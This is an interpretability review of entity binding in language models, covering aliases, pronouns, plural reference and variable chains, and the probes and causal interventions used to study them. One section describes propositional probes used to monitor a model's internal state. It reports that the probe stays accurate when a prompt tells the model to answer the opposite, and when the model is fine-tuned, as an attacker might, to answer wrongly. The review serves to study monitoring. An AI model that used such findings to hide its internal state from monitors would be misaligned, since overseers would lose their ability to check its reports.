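| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

The intervention copied the last token's activation from the second prompt into the original just before the model looks up its answer. If that activation holds a place, which would be place 2, the model will answer jam. If it holds the name Ann, the model will answer ale, because Ann loves ale in the original. If it holds a pointer to pie, the model will answer pie.

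Each of these happened. Place decided the answer almost alone at the beginning and end of a list of 20. In the middle, the model relied more on the other two mechanisms. Place accounted for only about 20% of answers there, and many others came from neighbouring groups. The model mostly used the lexical mechanism when the question asked for the last item in a group and the reflexive mechanism when it asked for the first.

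A pointer to pie is hard to tell apart from the answer "pie". To distinguish them, the researchers changed the second prompt's answer to "cod", which the original prompt did not mention. Copying the activation at the same layer into the original prompt no longer produced the second prompt's answer, as expected if the activation held a pointer, which would have nothing to point to. Copying the activation one layer later, after the lookup, did produce "cod".

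They then combined the mechanisms in a formula for the score of group i:

score(i) = w_pos × N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex × [i = i_L] + w_ref × [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select. N is a bell curve whose width depends on i_P, and each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. They fitted the weights to the probabilities that Gemma-2-2B gave to each group after such interventions. The formula's "95% agreement" is a similarity of 0.95 between its probabilities and the model's, on a scale where 1 means identical. A version that always picked the group at i_P scored 0.44, worse than giving every group the same probability (0.50).

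The study tested nine models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two tasks, and two of those models on all ten tasks. Its main pattern held throughout. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), a paper on testing causal explanations, also found that the positional account fits Gemma-2-2B well at the edges of a list and poorly in the middle. Slides by Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, *How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities*, report that models rely less on position as lists grow, but accuracy stays above 98%, so the change can't be detected from accuracy alone.

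The lexical mechanism has a problem with aliases. If the prompt gives Alice's country as France and introduces Carol as another name for Alice, then when the question asks about Carol, a search for her name leads to the sentence that introduced the alias, not to the one about France. To answer, the model must either have already linked Carol directly to France or look up Alice next.

Which mechanism a model uses depends partly on its training. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) used the same kind of intervention and found that models trained on text alone mostly used position, while models also trained on images mostly matched content. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks from scratch on patterns such as ABA and ABB. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the networks handled new examples well, but swapping their internal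 code for the role A or B changed only 5% of answers. With 500 tokens or more, the swap changed nearly all of them. In a second task, matching entities with attributes, varied data also encouraged binding IDs. Good answers about aliases would therefore not show that a model has an abstract tag for the person.

### Relations in a grid and boxes that trade contents

A single order code is not enough when a text gives several facts about each person. If Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin, the model must link Berlin both to Jose and to the relation "lives in". Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found a code with two numbers, one for the entity and one for the relation. Berlin's code is entity 2, relation 2, like the position of a cell in a table.

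A regression method that looks for a few predictive directions recovered both numbers from the activations for attributes such as "Berlin". In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two to five directions at layer 15 were enough. Across 13 arrangements of people and relations, the regression explained about 95% of the variation in the numbers. Qwen3-8B had a similar grid.

To test whether the model uses the grid, they moved the activation for an attribute to 10,000 points across it. The model's score for that attribute was highest in the attribute's own cell and fell smoothly with distance. Moving the relation number by one place in an example within the question lowered the original answer's score and raised the score of the answer one cell over. Disturbing a random subspace of the same size had little effect.

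The relation number largely followed the order in which the text first introduced the relations, even when the researchers listed the later people's attributes in a different order. It therefore did not simply count what the text said about each person. The prompts also varied their wording, so that one person "hails from" a city and another "was born in" one. This suggests that a model can reuse a relation's number when the relation reappears, and may be able to do so when the wording has changed. If it did the same for people, a second name for the same person would get the first name's entity number.

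One test by Dai and colleagues comes close to testing an alias. In the prompt, a nurse lives in Singapore and a CEO lives in Canada. The prompt then describes the person living in Singapore as male and the person living in Canada as female, so "the person living in Canada" also refers to the CEO. Dai and colleagues recovered the correct entity number from the activation for "female" in about 95% of cases. This suggests that a fact stated under the second description gets the number of the person introduced under the first. But in their example, the two descriptions come in the same order as the nurse and the CEO, so the model could also get the number right by restarting its count. They only read the number in this test and did not change it. They also did not study how models assign these numbers, which matters most for an alias.

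An alias sentence also resembles an update, because it changes how the model should use what it has already read. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) studies updates with three boxes. Box R holds a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and then comes an instruction to swap the contents of R and S. The model could build a new record of all three boxes as soon as it reads this instruction, or it could keep the old record and redirect the lookup from R to S when asked about Box R.

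The patching experiments supported redirection. Information about the sock reached the answer from the place where the prompt first mentioned it, without passing through an updated Box R. Changing the activation just after the swap instruction had only a limited effect on answers about the box concerned, while changing it at the point of answering had a stronger effect on answers about all three boxes. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) likewise found that models tend to work out a box's contents when asked rather than keep a running record.

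In Gemma-2-9B, Oh and Demberg traced the process to 38 of the model's 672 attention heads. With only these heads active, accuracy was 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the full model and 0.34 for random sets of 38 heads. One group of heads seemed to determine where the model attends. Copying the group's attention pattern from a prompt that required a different place raised the score of the object in that place by 6.79. When the two prompts differed only in their objects, copying the pattern raised the score of the other prompt's object by only 0.26.

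Shifting the binding ID in this group's query vectors changed which ID the heads attended to most in 47% of cases, compared with 6% for a random shift. In the three other models, the same shift changed it in at most 6% of cases, although shifting the key vectors had a larger effect. The tests used a single swap, one-word objects and boxes named by letters, so they are weak evidence about ordinary stories.

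Redirection between two names corresponds to stored equality, since the model keeps its old record and follows an instruction that leads from one entry to another. The comparison works best when the alias comes after the facts, because later text cannot change the activations at earlier tokens and the model has to add something new. If the alias comes first, the model could give both names the same tag before it processes any facts. Anderson drew the same contrast between people who learned an identity before the facts and people who learned it afterward.

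### Would an alias get the first name's tag?

Paired tags on a name and an attribute show only that the model associates the two, as it does "Alice" and "France", not that they refer to the same thing. Given "Alice is also called Carol", the model might represent "Carol" as another attribute of Alice, like her country. "Carol" would then carry the attribute tag a₀, whereas in a merged representation it would have to carry the entity tag e₀. A probe that only identifies which pair a tag belongs to would give the same result in both cases.

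An experiment could separate the two accounts with a prompt like "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand. Bob is also called Dave. Alice is also called Carol." These names have no connection outside the prompt, so the model cannot get the equality from its weights. The aliases come in reverse order, so if the model restarted its count at the aliases, Carol would get the same number as Bob.

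Changing Carol's tag and checking whether her country changes would not show whether she shares Alice's tag or has her own tag and a link to Alice. If she shares Alice's tag, replacing it with Bob's would change the answer to Thailand. The answer could also become Thailand if she has her own place in the order, after Dave, because moving her back one place could give her Dave's link to Bob.

It would be better to swap the tags of Alice and Bob wherever those two names occur, and freeze the activations at "Carol" and "Dave". The accounts then predict different answers:

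| Question | If Carol has her own copy of Alice's tag | If Carol leads to Alice, whose tag the model then looks up |
|---|---|---|
| Where does Alice live? | Thailand | Thailand |
| Where does Carol live? | France | Thailand |

The first question checks that the swap worked. If Alice's answer stays the same, the model is finding her country in some other way, perhaps by the lexical mechanism, and Carol's answer cannot be interpreted. Short prompts should help because models rely more on order in short lists and are less likely to lose track of the pairs. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how many pairs a model can hold before its recall falls halfway to chance. Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters reached that point at three to six pairs, while Qwen2.5-3B reached the test's limit of 24.

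A second prompt should replace "is also called" with "is a friend of", because the token for "Carol" comes just after "Alice" in both sentences and may carry traces of Alice for that reason alone. *Slot Machines* (2026) patches representations of the current and previous entities separately to test whether models use such traces. If Carol seems to have Alice's tag even when the two are only friends, the result is not evidence about identity. In "Carol is another name for Alice", the token for "Carol" comes before the model has processed "Alice", so any shared tag would have to appear later in the sentence.

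The experimenter could also add a new fact, "Carol likes plums", and examine the tag on "plums". If Carol and Alice share a tag, the tag on "plums" should pair with it, and the model should be able to connect plums with Alice without a further lookup. If Carol has her own tag, the tag on "plums" should pair with hers, and the model would need the alias sentence to make that connection.

None of the studies described here ran this experiment, and it is unclear whether anyone else has. Feng and Steinhardt gave each person one name, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues made every entity in a prompt distinct. The test with the nurse and the CEO referred to one person in two ways but did not intervene on either description's tag.

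## Probes that read bindings, and whether the model uses what they read

Swapping tags shows that a model uses them, but it doesn't list which attribute belongs to which person. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built a probe that produces such a list from the model's activations. Given the prompt "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist," it should recover the propositions WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist) without asking the model a question.

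The probe first runs four linear classifiers on every token, one each for names, countries, jobs and foods. Each classifier outputs a value, such as "nurse", or nothing. The method works only for the 60 names, 16 countries, 14 jobs and 41 foods that the classifiers cover. In the example, they detect Greg, Laura, nurse and physicist, but not who has which job. To match names to jobs, the probe measures how similar their activations are within a binding subspace, a small set of directions that carry the binding IDs Feng and Steinhardt discovered.

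### Finding the subspace

A simpler way to find these directions would be to label many matching pairs and train a bilinear probe on them. Feng and colleagues argue that such a probe could capture only the variation present in its training examples. They used the model's own answers instead. The model was Tulu-2-13B, whose activations have 5,120 numbers each. For a prompt such as "Greg lives in Peru. Laura lives in Italy," the method goes like this:

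1. Estimate the difference between the two names' tags, and between the two countries' tags, by averaging over 200 prompts.
2. Move both names' tags to their midpoint and do the same for the countries. The model can no longer tell who lives where, so it gives the right answer a probability of about 0.5.
3. Add a vector x to Greg's activation and subtract it from Laura's. Add a vector y to Peru's and subtract it from Italy's.
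4. Measure F(x, y), the average probability of the right country for the two people.

F should rise above 0.5 only if x and y lie along directions that the model matches with each other. Changing the names alone cannot help, since the countries' tags are still identical. The matrix of second derivatives, H = ∇ₓ∇ᵧF, therefore records which directions match. A standard decomposition, H = USVᵀ, sorts them by strength, and the 50 strongest form the binding subspace. The similarity of two tokens s and t is then

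d(Zₛ, Zₜ) = Zₛᵀ U S² Uᵀ Zₜ

where Zₛ and Zₜ are their activations at layer 15, and U and S keep only the top 50 directions. The formula multiplies the two activations' coordinates in the subspace and gives more weight to directions that affect the model's answers more.

As an invented example, suppose there are only two directions, with weights of 4 and 1 in S². Greg is at (3, 1), nurse at (2, 1), Laura at (−3, 1) and physicist at (−2, 1). Greg and nurse score 4 × 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 × 1 = 25, while Greg and physicist score 4 × 3 × (−2) + 1 × 1 × 1 = −23. Laura scores −23 with nurse and 25 with physicist. The probe assigns each job to the name with the higher score, which yields the two correct propositions.

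Interventions confirmed that the model uses the subspace. In prompts about three people, swapping two names' components along the 50 directions made the model swap their countries. Swapping components in random subspaces could not do this without also changing which names the activations represented.

Feng and colleagues also used gradient descent to search for a subspace in which swaps would work. They found one that worked for the first and second person but not for the second and third. When they used this subspace to measure similarity, it almost never recovered all of a prompt's propositions. A learned intervention can evidently succeed on the cases it was trained for without finding the directions that carry the binding in general.

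### Right propositions, wrong answers

The test prompts described two people, each with a country, a job and a food, or six propositions in all. Feng and colleagues generated the prompts from templates, had GPT-3.5-turbo rewrite them as short stories, and had it translate the stories into Spanish. They trained the probe only on prompts generated from templates. In the table, "exact" is the share of prompts for which all six decoded propositions were right, and "overlap" is the number of propositions in both the decoded and the true set, divided by the number in either.

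| Prompts | Probe: exact | Probe: overlap | Asking the model: exact | Asking the model: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stories | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Templates, told to answer the opposite | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| Stories, told to answer the opposite | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Spanish stories, told to answer the opposite | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
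| Spanish stories, model trained to answer them wrongly | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Some of the errors in Spanish are unrelated to binding, because the food classifier found the right foods in only 58% of those prompts. When a random subspace replaced the real one, the overlap on templates was 0.33, about what one would expect from finding the right values and pairing them at random.

Adding "Always answer the opposite" to the start of a prompt ruined the model's answers but barely affected the probe. For the table's last row, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers in Spanish, as an attacker might. The model never answered correctly after that, while the probe's overlap fell only from 0.78 to 0.68. The probe's exact score fell further, from 0.26 to 0.09, so the fine-tuning did some damage to what the probe reads.

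They found a weaker version of the same gap with stereotypes. When a prompt made the nurse male and the CEO female, the probe was less biased than the model's answers but still biased, which suggests that stereotypes affect the binding itself as well as the answer. The grid method of Dai and colleagues did better on this test, with almost the same accuracy whether or not the prompt matched the stereotype.

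This matters for aliases because a wrong answer can have more than one cause. If a model reads "Greg is also called Jack" and then gets Jack's job wrong, it may have failed to connect the names, or it may have connected them and made a mistake later.

### How an alias would score

Feng and colleagues came close to testing an alias. In an appendix, they plotted the similarity for prompts that introduce two people and then call them "the former" and "the latter". Each phrase had the same binding vector as the person it referred to, whichever phrase came first. That looks like one shared tag per person, though "the former" is an unusual alias because it has no meaning apart from the name it refers back to.

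A larger test gave less clear results. Some prompts introduced Alice and Bob as friends, then gave the country of "the latter" before that of "the former". The probe recovered both countries correctly in 44% of them. Pairing at random would give 25%, and pairing by order alone would give 0%. In most of its failures the probe assigned both countries to the same person, and forbidding this raised accuracy to 76%. The subspace thus seems to carry both the meaning of the sentence and the order of mention. Some of the probe's errors may come from the model itself, because the model's own answers became much less accurate on a sentence with a similar order, "Alice, unlike Bob who lives in Germany, lives in France."

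The bigger problem is that the measure gives a high score to any two tokens that belong together. Greg and nurse score 25 in the example above, but that isn't evidence that the model has merged them. If "Greg is also called Jack" puts Jack at (2, 1), Greg and Jack also score 25, whether the model treats Jack as the same man or as an attribute of Greg. Like paired tags, a high score shows only association, so the measure needs the same comparison with "is a friend of".

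Feng and colleagues suspect that a name and its attribute carry the same binding vector at around layer 15, and that the attribute's vector changes afterward. They suspect this because the model reads the name's vector at around layer 15 but the attribute's at around layer 30. If they are right, an alias that the model first handles as an attribute would already have the vector that the model reads on names. A question about Jack could then lead directly to "nurse", even though the model has nothing that represents Greg and Jack as identical. This would work like a merged representation for that prompt, and it would be hard to say what it lacked.

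### Two people on one token

The binding subspace gives each token one position, as though a token could belong to only one person. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey looked for tokens that hold information about several people. They wrote 10,000 prompts in which a user describes eight characters in four sentences each. Each description implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery, without naming it. They took activations at the full stops from layer 45 of 64 in Qwen3-32B. At each full stop, they used a probe to predict the trait of every character described so far.

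"The current character is brave" and "the previous character is brave" might lie along different directions, so an ordinary probe with one set of weights could miss one of them. The multi-slot probe has K sets of weights, called slots, and learns which to use. For entity e and the activation hₜ at token t, it computes

α(e, t) = softmax(Rₑᵀ hₜ)  
z(k, t) = Wₖᵀ hₜ, for each slot k  
p(e, t) = softmax(Σₖ αₖ(e, t) z(k, t))

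Softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The first line uses the entity's routing weights Rₑ to set how much each slot counts. The second gives each slot's scores for the 15 traits, and the third combines them into a probability for each trait. All eight characters share the same slots, but each has its own routing weights, and training adjusts the slots and weights together.

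Across all characters and positions, the probe's accuracy was 29.7% with one slot, 47.0% with two and 56.3% with four, compared with 6.7% for guessing. The slots were not assigned roles in training, but one came to specialise in the current character, meaning the one being described, and another in the previous character. The weights for these two slots had a correlation of only 0.11, so a probe for one would read the other poorly. Accuracy was nearly perfect for the current character and high for the previous one. It dropped for earlier characters, except the first, whose trait remained readable well into the prompt. Separate classifiers for each position and character showed the same pattern, so the probe's design did not create it.

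Patching and similar tests then showed what the model does with the information about the previous character. The tests used lists of six characters with one trait each, such as "Zed is strong. Alice is tall. Bob is cool," continuing with Carol, David and Elaine.

Bogdan and Lindsey asked a model "Who came after Alice?" in a prompt where the answer was Bob. They then wrote a second prompt with Alice's and Carol's names swapped, which made the answer David, and copied the activations for Bob's and David's sentences from the second prompt into the first. Those sentences have the same words in both prompts, and only the person who came before each one differs. The copy shifted the model's answer from Bob toward David, so the model must use the traces of Alice on Bob's tokens to work out who followed her.

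In a second test, the researchers asked the model whether any neighbours had opposite traits. When they added the direction for "the previous character is uncool" to the token "cool", the model became more likely to say yes. This worked when they changed the input to the MLPs, which process one position at a time, but not when they changed what later tokens could retrieve by attention.

Direct questions gave a different result. When the model had to say whether anyone in the list was tall, or name the tall character, patching Alice's own tokens changed the answer, and patching Bob's had virtually no effect. A probe could read Alice's height from Bob's tokens, but the model did not use that information to answer either question.

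So a probe can find Alice's traits on Bob's tokens even though the model correctly treats them as different people. A pair probe that compared tokens for shared traits could therefore mistake neighbours for aliases. A researcher could use the slots to tell the two apart, by learning the directions for "the current character is tall" and "the previous character is tall" from ordinary lists and then looking for both at "Jack" in "Greg is tall. Greg is also called Jack." If the trait appears only along the "previous character" direction, Jack's token carries information about a neighbour. If it appears along the "current character" direction, the model treats Jack himself as tall. This test wouldn't show whether Jack shares Greg's representation or has received a copy of his trait.

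It's unclear how far the limit on direct questions extends to stronger models. Bogdan and Lindsey also tested sentences that encourage a model to put two bindings on one word, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance when it had to say who prepared or consumed what. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the best of those tested, mostly answered correctly on the original sentences too, but the researchers could not examine their internals to see how.

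### Random labels, and the case against them

A probe can also score well because it has learned the answers itself. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, also trained each probe on a control task with the same inputs but random labels. For parts of speech, they gave each distinct word one random tag, so "cat" might always be labelled a verb. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

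A linear probe on activations from ELMo, an early language model, got 97.2% of the parts of speech and 71.2% of the random tags right, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes differ widely in selectivity even though their part-of-speech accuracy is nearly the same.

Their bilinear probe is more relevant here because, like a pair probe, it compares two words at a time. It scored 89.0% at finding the word on which each word in a sentence depends grammatically. It still scored 82.4% when random rules replaced grammar, so a pair probe can evidently memorise a great deal. To check a pair probe for aliases, a researcher could match each name with a random one, such as Cicero with Gagarin, and train the same probe to classify these pairs as identical. If it learned them almost as well as the real aliases, its success with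 Cicero and Tully would reveal little about the model.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because the first layer makes word identity easier to read. Similarly, a pair probe that succeeds in an early layer might be reading clearly encoded spellings and using a pairing that the probe itself learned. The result would look the same as if the model had merged the entities early.

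Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea of preferring probes that are bad at memorising. They define the goal of probing as estimating mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

which is how much knowing the activation R reduces uncertainty about the label T. In expectation, any imperfect probe gives too low an estimate, so one should use the best probe available, however complex. They add that memorising is a normal part of knowing a language. That is certainly true of aliases, since nothing about the word "Tully" reveals that it means Cicero. But what matters here is whether the model or the probe did the memorising, and mutual information cannot settle that.

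Pimentel and colleagues prove the stronger result that if different sentences always produce different activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about any such label as the sentence does. A perfect probe could therefore identify Tully as Cicero from the spelling alone, whether the model had merged the two names, linked them or never connected them. The accounts can differ only in how easy the information is to extract and in how the model uses it. Pimentel and colleagues call for a proper measure of ease of extraction but do not offer one.

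They do offer a different baseline, the control function, which compares a probe on the full activations with one on a reduced version of them, such as the identity of the word. Activations from the language model BERT added only 4.4% to what ordinary word vectors provided for English parts of speech, and 12.2% for grammatical relations. For aliases, one could train one probe on activations and another on spellings, then compare them on names that neither has seen. Spellings should help little with new pairs like Cicero and Tully, so any advantage for the activations would have to come from the model.

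Other replies concern the random labels themselves. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that selectivity ranked its method last, contradicting its other tests, and it questions the assumption that the activations cannot help in learning random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels, including those for the probe itself, and reports that this removes the need to tune a probe for selectivity. Part of the dispute is about which of two errors to worry about. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a result by Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), who split a probe's loss into the uncertainty of the labels, minus the information in the activations, plus the probe's own error. A poor score may therefore come from too little information in the activations or from the probe's error.

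Random labels are also irrelevant when a probe has nothing to memorise, as *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues about its probes for counting characters. If every prompt invents new aliases, a probe has no fixed pairings to learn and is more likely to rely on the order of the names. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) faced a similar problem because a state's position in the text helped to predict its label. It trained control probes on labels shuffled only among states at the same position, which preserves whatever position can predict. All 50 real probes beat these controls. An alias experiment could shuffle the labels "same person" and "different person" among prompts that mention the names in the same places. *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends another baseline, the best possible classifier based on surface differences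 between the two sets of examples. For aliases, those differences would include "also called" versus "a friend of".

A failed probe shows only that a probe of that kind could not read the property at that layer and token. Dai and colleagues found that directions learned from one subject, such as cities, often predicted the entity and relation numbers poorly for another. Predictions improved when the researchers shifted the activations by the average difference between the two subjects. A pair probe trained on politicians might fail on singers for the same reason, even if the model handled both kinds of alias in the same way.

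The second slot raised the question of whether the model uses what the probe reads, and passing every control does not answer it. The obvious test is to remove the probe's direction and see whether the model's answers change. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction does not show whether the information is necessary, because the model may hold the same information along other directions, where a newly trained probe could find it. If the answers about Jack stay the same after the direction that ties him to Greg is removed, a researcher should train a second probe on the altered activations before concluding that the model never needed the tie.

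## Causal tests with pronouns, plurals and variables set equal

Texts most often refer back to someone with a pronoun, and language models often pick the wrong one. Suppose a prompt introduces a technician as "they" and then a customer as "she", and ends with a sentence that names the technician again and leaves a blank for the pronoun. The right answer is "they". In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) gave ten models prompts like this and let them choose between "he", "she" and "they". Llama-3.1-70B was right 90.4% of the time without the sentence about the customer and 48.8% of the time with it. Gemma-2-9B fell from 93.6% to 80.4%.

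Three mechanisms could produce the answer. With group binding, the model stores the technician and "they" as one unit and retrieves the pronoun along with the occupation. With recency, it repeats the last pronoun in the text, which is "she". With stereotype, it uses the pronoun it associates with technicians from training, which for most of these models is "he". The model's answer shows which mechanism determined the output, but the others may have been active too.

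### Learning which directions to swap

To look for all three, Trinley and colleagues used Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), a method that Geiger, Wu and others proposed in 2023. It performs the subspace swap described earlier, but learns which directions to swap:

1. Choose a hypothesis, such as group binding, and a pair of prompts called the base and the source. Work out what the model should answer to the base if it took the relevant quantity from the source.
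2. Rotate both activations with a matrix R, replace some coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotate back.
3. Adjust R by gradient descent until the model gives the predicted answer as often as possible.
4. Repeat the swap on other pairs of prompts. The share of predicted answers is the interchange intervention accuracy.

With h for the base activation and h* for the source activation, the swap is

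h′ = Rᵀ(M ⊙ Rh* + (1 − M) ⊙ Rh)

where ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate and M is 1 for the coordinates to replace and 0 for the rest. In ordinary DAS the researcher has to choose how many to replace. Boundless DAS learns this as well, by letting M take values in between:

Mᵢ = σ((i − c₁)/β) × σ((c₂ − i)/β)

Here i is the coordinate's number, c₁ and c₂ are learned boundaries, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Trinley and colleagues lowered β from 50 to 0.1 during training, which pushes each Mᵢ towards 0 or 1.

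They ran this search on six of the models, at every second layer. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer for each mechanism. Guessing among three pronouns would give about 0.33.

| Model | Group binding | Recency | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
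| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

These scores are hard to interpret because two mechanisms often predict the same pronoun, so a subspace for one can score well because of the other. Trinley and colleagues therefore built three datasets of 14,400 examples, each designed to isolate one mechanism by making the other two agree in the source prompt, and tested every learned subspace on all three. The recency subspace behaved differently from the other two. In Gemma-2-9B, it scored 0.99 on the dataset that isolates recency and 0.00 on the one that isolates stereotype. The group binding and stereotype subspaces tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. In Qwen2.5-7B, they scored 0.94 and 0.81 on the dataset that isolates stereotype, and 0.32 and 0.39 on the one that isolates recency.

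This may be because, in most of the models, a few attention heads seem to copy an occupation and its pronoun as a unit, whether the pronoun comes from the prompt or from a stereotype. Zeroing 11 of these heads in OLMo-2-1B cut accuracy from 0.94 to 0.16, while zeroing 11 random heads lowered it by only 0.07. A second mechanism, which usually involves many heads, repeats recent words. In Qwen2.5-7B, zeroing one of its heads raised accuracy from 0.46 to 0.90, so the two mechanisms seem to compete.

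If names work the same way, a model could use the same directions to represent an equality stated in a prompt and one learned in training. A story in which "Tully" is another name for Caesar would then compete directly with what the model learned about Tully in training, and the two kinds of equality would be harder to study separately.

Trinley and colleagues also report that the three mechanisms together account for 91 to 99.5% of model behaviour. This figure is less impressive than it sounds. It comes from replacing the whole residual stream at one layer, without any learned subspace, and fitting the resulting probabilities with

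logit(a) = w_G × [a = g] + w_R(r) × [a = r] + w_S(s) × [a = s]

where g, r and s are the pronouns that group binding, recency and stereotype predict. As with Gur-Arieh and colleagues' formula, the percentages are similarities between predicted and actual probabilities. With only three possible answers, high similarity is easy to get. For Llama-3.1-8B the full formula scored 0.970, and a formula with only the stereotype term scored 0.932. Leaving out group binding made little difference in most models, and raised the score from 0.953 to 0.975 in OLMo-2-13B. Leaving out both recency and stereotype lowered it from 0.915 to 0.700 in Qwen2.5-7B.

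So the mechanism closest to keeping track of a person seems to contribute the least. Even group binding may not require the model to recognise that two expressions stand for one person. The last sentence of the prompt repeats the words "the technician", so the model could retrieve "they" as an attribute of the technician, just as it would retrieve a country. The prompts were also multiple choice, and Feng and Steinhardt found an unusual form of binding in that format.

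### Two people behind one pronoun

A plural pronoun has to refer to more than one entity at once. Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026), in *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, compared plural prompts such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at" with singular prompts in which "bike" replaces "sister". A model tends to continue the plural prompt with "them" and the singular one with "her". They kept only the plural prompts on which the model preferred the plural pronoun, then copied activations from the singular prompts into the plural ones to see which attention heads mattered. The main model was Qwen3-1.7B, and they found similar circuits in Qwen3-0.6B and GPT2-medium.

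They describe three groups of heads. In layer 13, one head connects each pronoun to an earlier mention, so that "he" attends to "John" and "her" to "Mary". Heads in layers 15 to 21 then identify the group. The most influential of them, in layer 17, attends to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister". If the phrase is "Mary and her bike", its attention stops at "her", and if the phrase is "Mary with her sister", it hardly attends to the second person. Finally, two heads in layer 23 determine the pronoun. At the last word of the prompt, they attend to both "Mary" and "sister" when the answer is "them", but mainly to "Mary" when the answer is "her".

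The information about the group seems to be stored at the second person's token. Replacing what the layer 23 heads read from "sister" sharply lowered the probability of "them", while replacing the query at the last word had no effect. This makes sense because "sister" is the only one of the two people's tokens that can carry information about both. The heads' roles are less certain, since Dang and colleagues inferred them largely from where the heads attend.

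The model can probably still retrieve the two people separately. The final heads attend to each person's own token, so the model does not seem to replace the pair with one new entry. Later text also cannot change the activations at "Mary", and "her" remains a possible continuation of the plural prompts. However, Dang and colleagues did not ask about the group and then about one of its members using the same prompt. A direct test could add that Mary wore a red coat and her sister a blue one, then patch the colour of one coat and check whether the model's answer about the other coat changes.

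Attention from one name to another doesn't show that the model has merged them, just as "them" attends to both Mary and her sister without making the two women one person. If "Carol" attends to "Alice" after a sentence that equates them, the attention may carry a copy of Alice's tag or only a pointer to her. Both a merged representation and a stored equality need such a step, because the second name has to get its information from the first.

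### Copying a value along a chain

Equalities are more explicit in simple computer programs. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million parameters on programs with 16 assignments and a final query. Each assignment set a variable to a digit or to another variable. The answer was up to four steps away, and other chains of assignments served as distractors. The trained model got more than 99.9% of new programs right.

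Suppose a program contains these lines, somewhere after its first two:

a = 5  
b = a  
c = b  
#c:

The model must give the value of c on the last line. It could look up c, then b, then a, and find 5, or it could pass the 5 forward earlier, so that the line for c already holds it when the model reaches the query. To find out which it does, the researchers ran the model on a second program with a different digit in place of the 5. They copied activations from that run into the original run, one token and layer at a time, and recorded where this changed the answer.

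The 5 moved to later tokens in later layers. Up to about layer 6, copying worked at the token "5". In the next layers it worked at the "a" in "b = a", and then at the "b" in "c = b". By layer 10 the digit had reached the "c" in the query, and heads in layer 11 moved it to the colon, where the model writes its answer. One head in layer 8 handled more than one step of the chain, which suggests that the model uses similar representations at each step.

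The model therefore assigns each variable its value at tokens that precede the query, though only in the middle layers. The tokens in "b = a" cannot depend on the query, since they come before it. The same 5 would have been present there if the query had been for b.

The model handles programs differently when the answer is on the first line. Early in training, it learned to predict the first line's digit, which helped raise its accuracy from 12% to 56%. The finished model still moves that digit to the final colon in its first layers, and seems to override it only when the answer is elsewhere. An experiment on aliases should therefore not always give the relevant fact first.

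A different test seems to conflict with this picture. Linear probes at the end of each line recovered at most 30.9% of the values of assigned variables, and the complete list of values in only 8.9% of cases. Wu, Geiger and Millière suggest that the model tracks only the bindings it needs. But the query comes after these lines, so the model has no information about which bindings it will need when it processes them. It may store most values at the right-hand sides of their own lines, which these probes did not cover.

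Passing the digit one step at a time may not be the whole mechanism. The model did well on programs with chains of up to 13 steps, provided the answer was not on the first two lines, and 13 successive moves would not fit into 12 layers. The model might combine steps, for example by working out that c equals a before the 5 arrives, which would be much closer to an equality between variables. Or these programs may be easier because a 13-line chain leaves little room for distractors.

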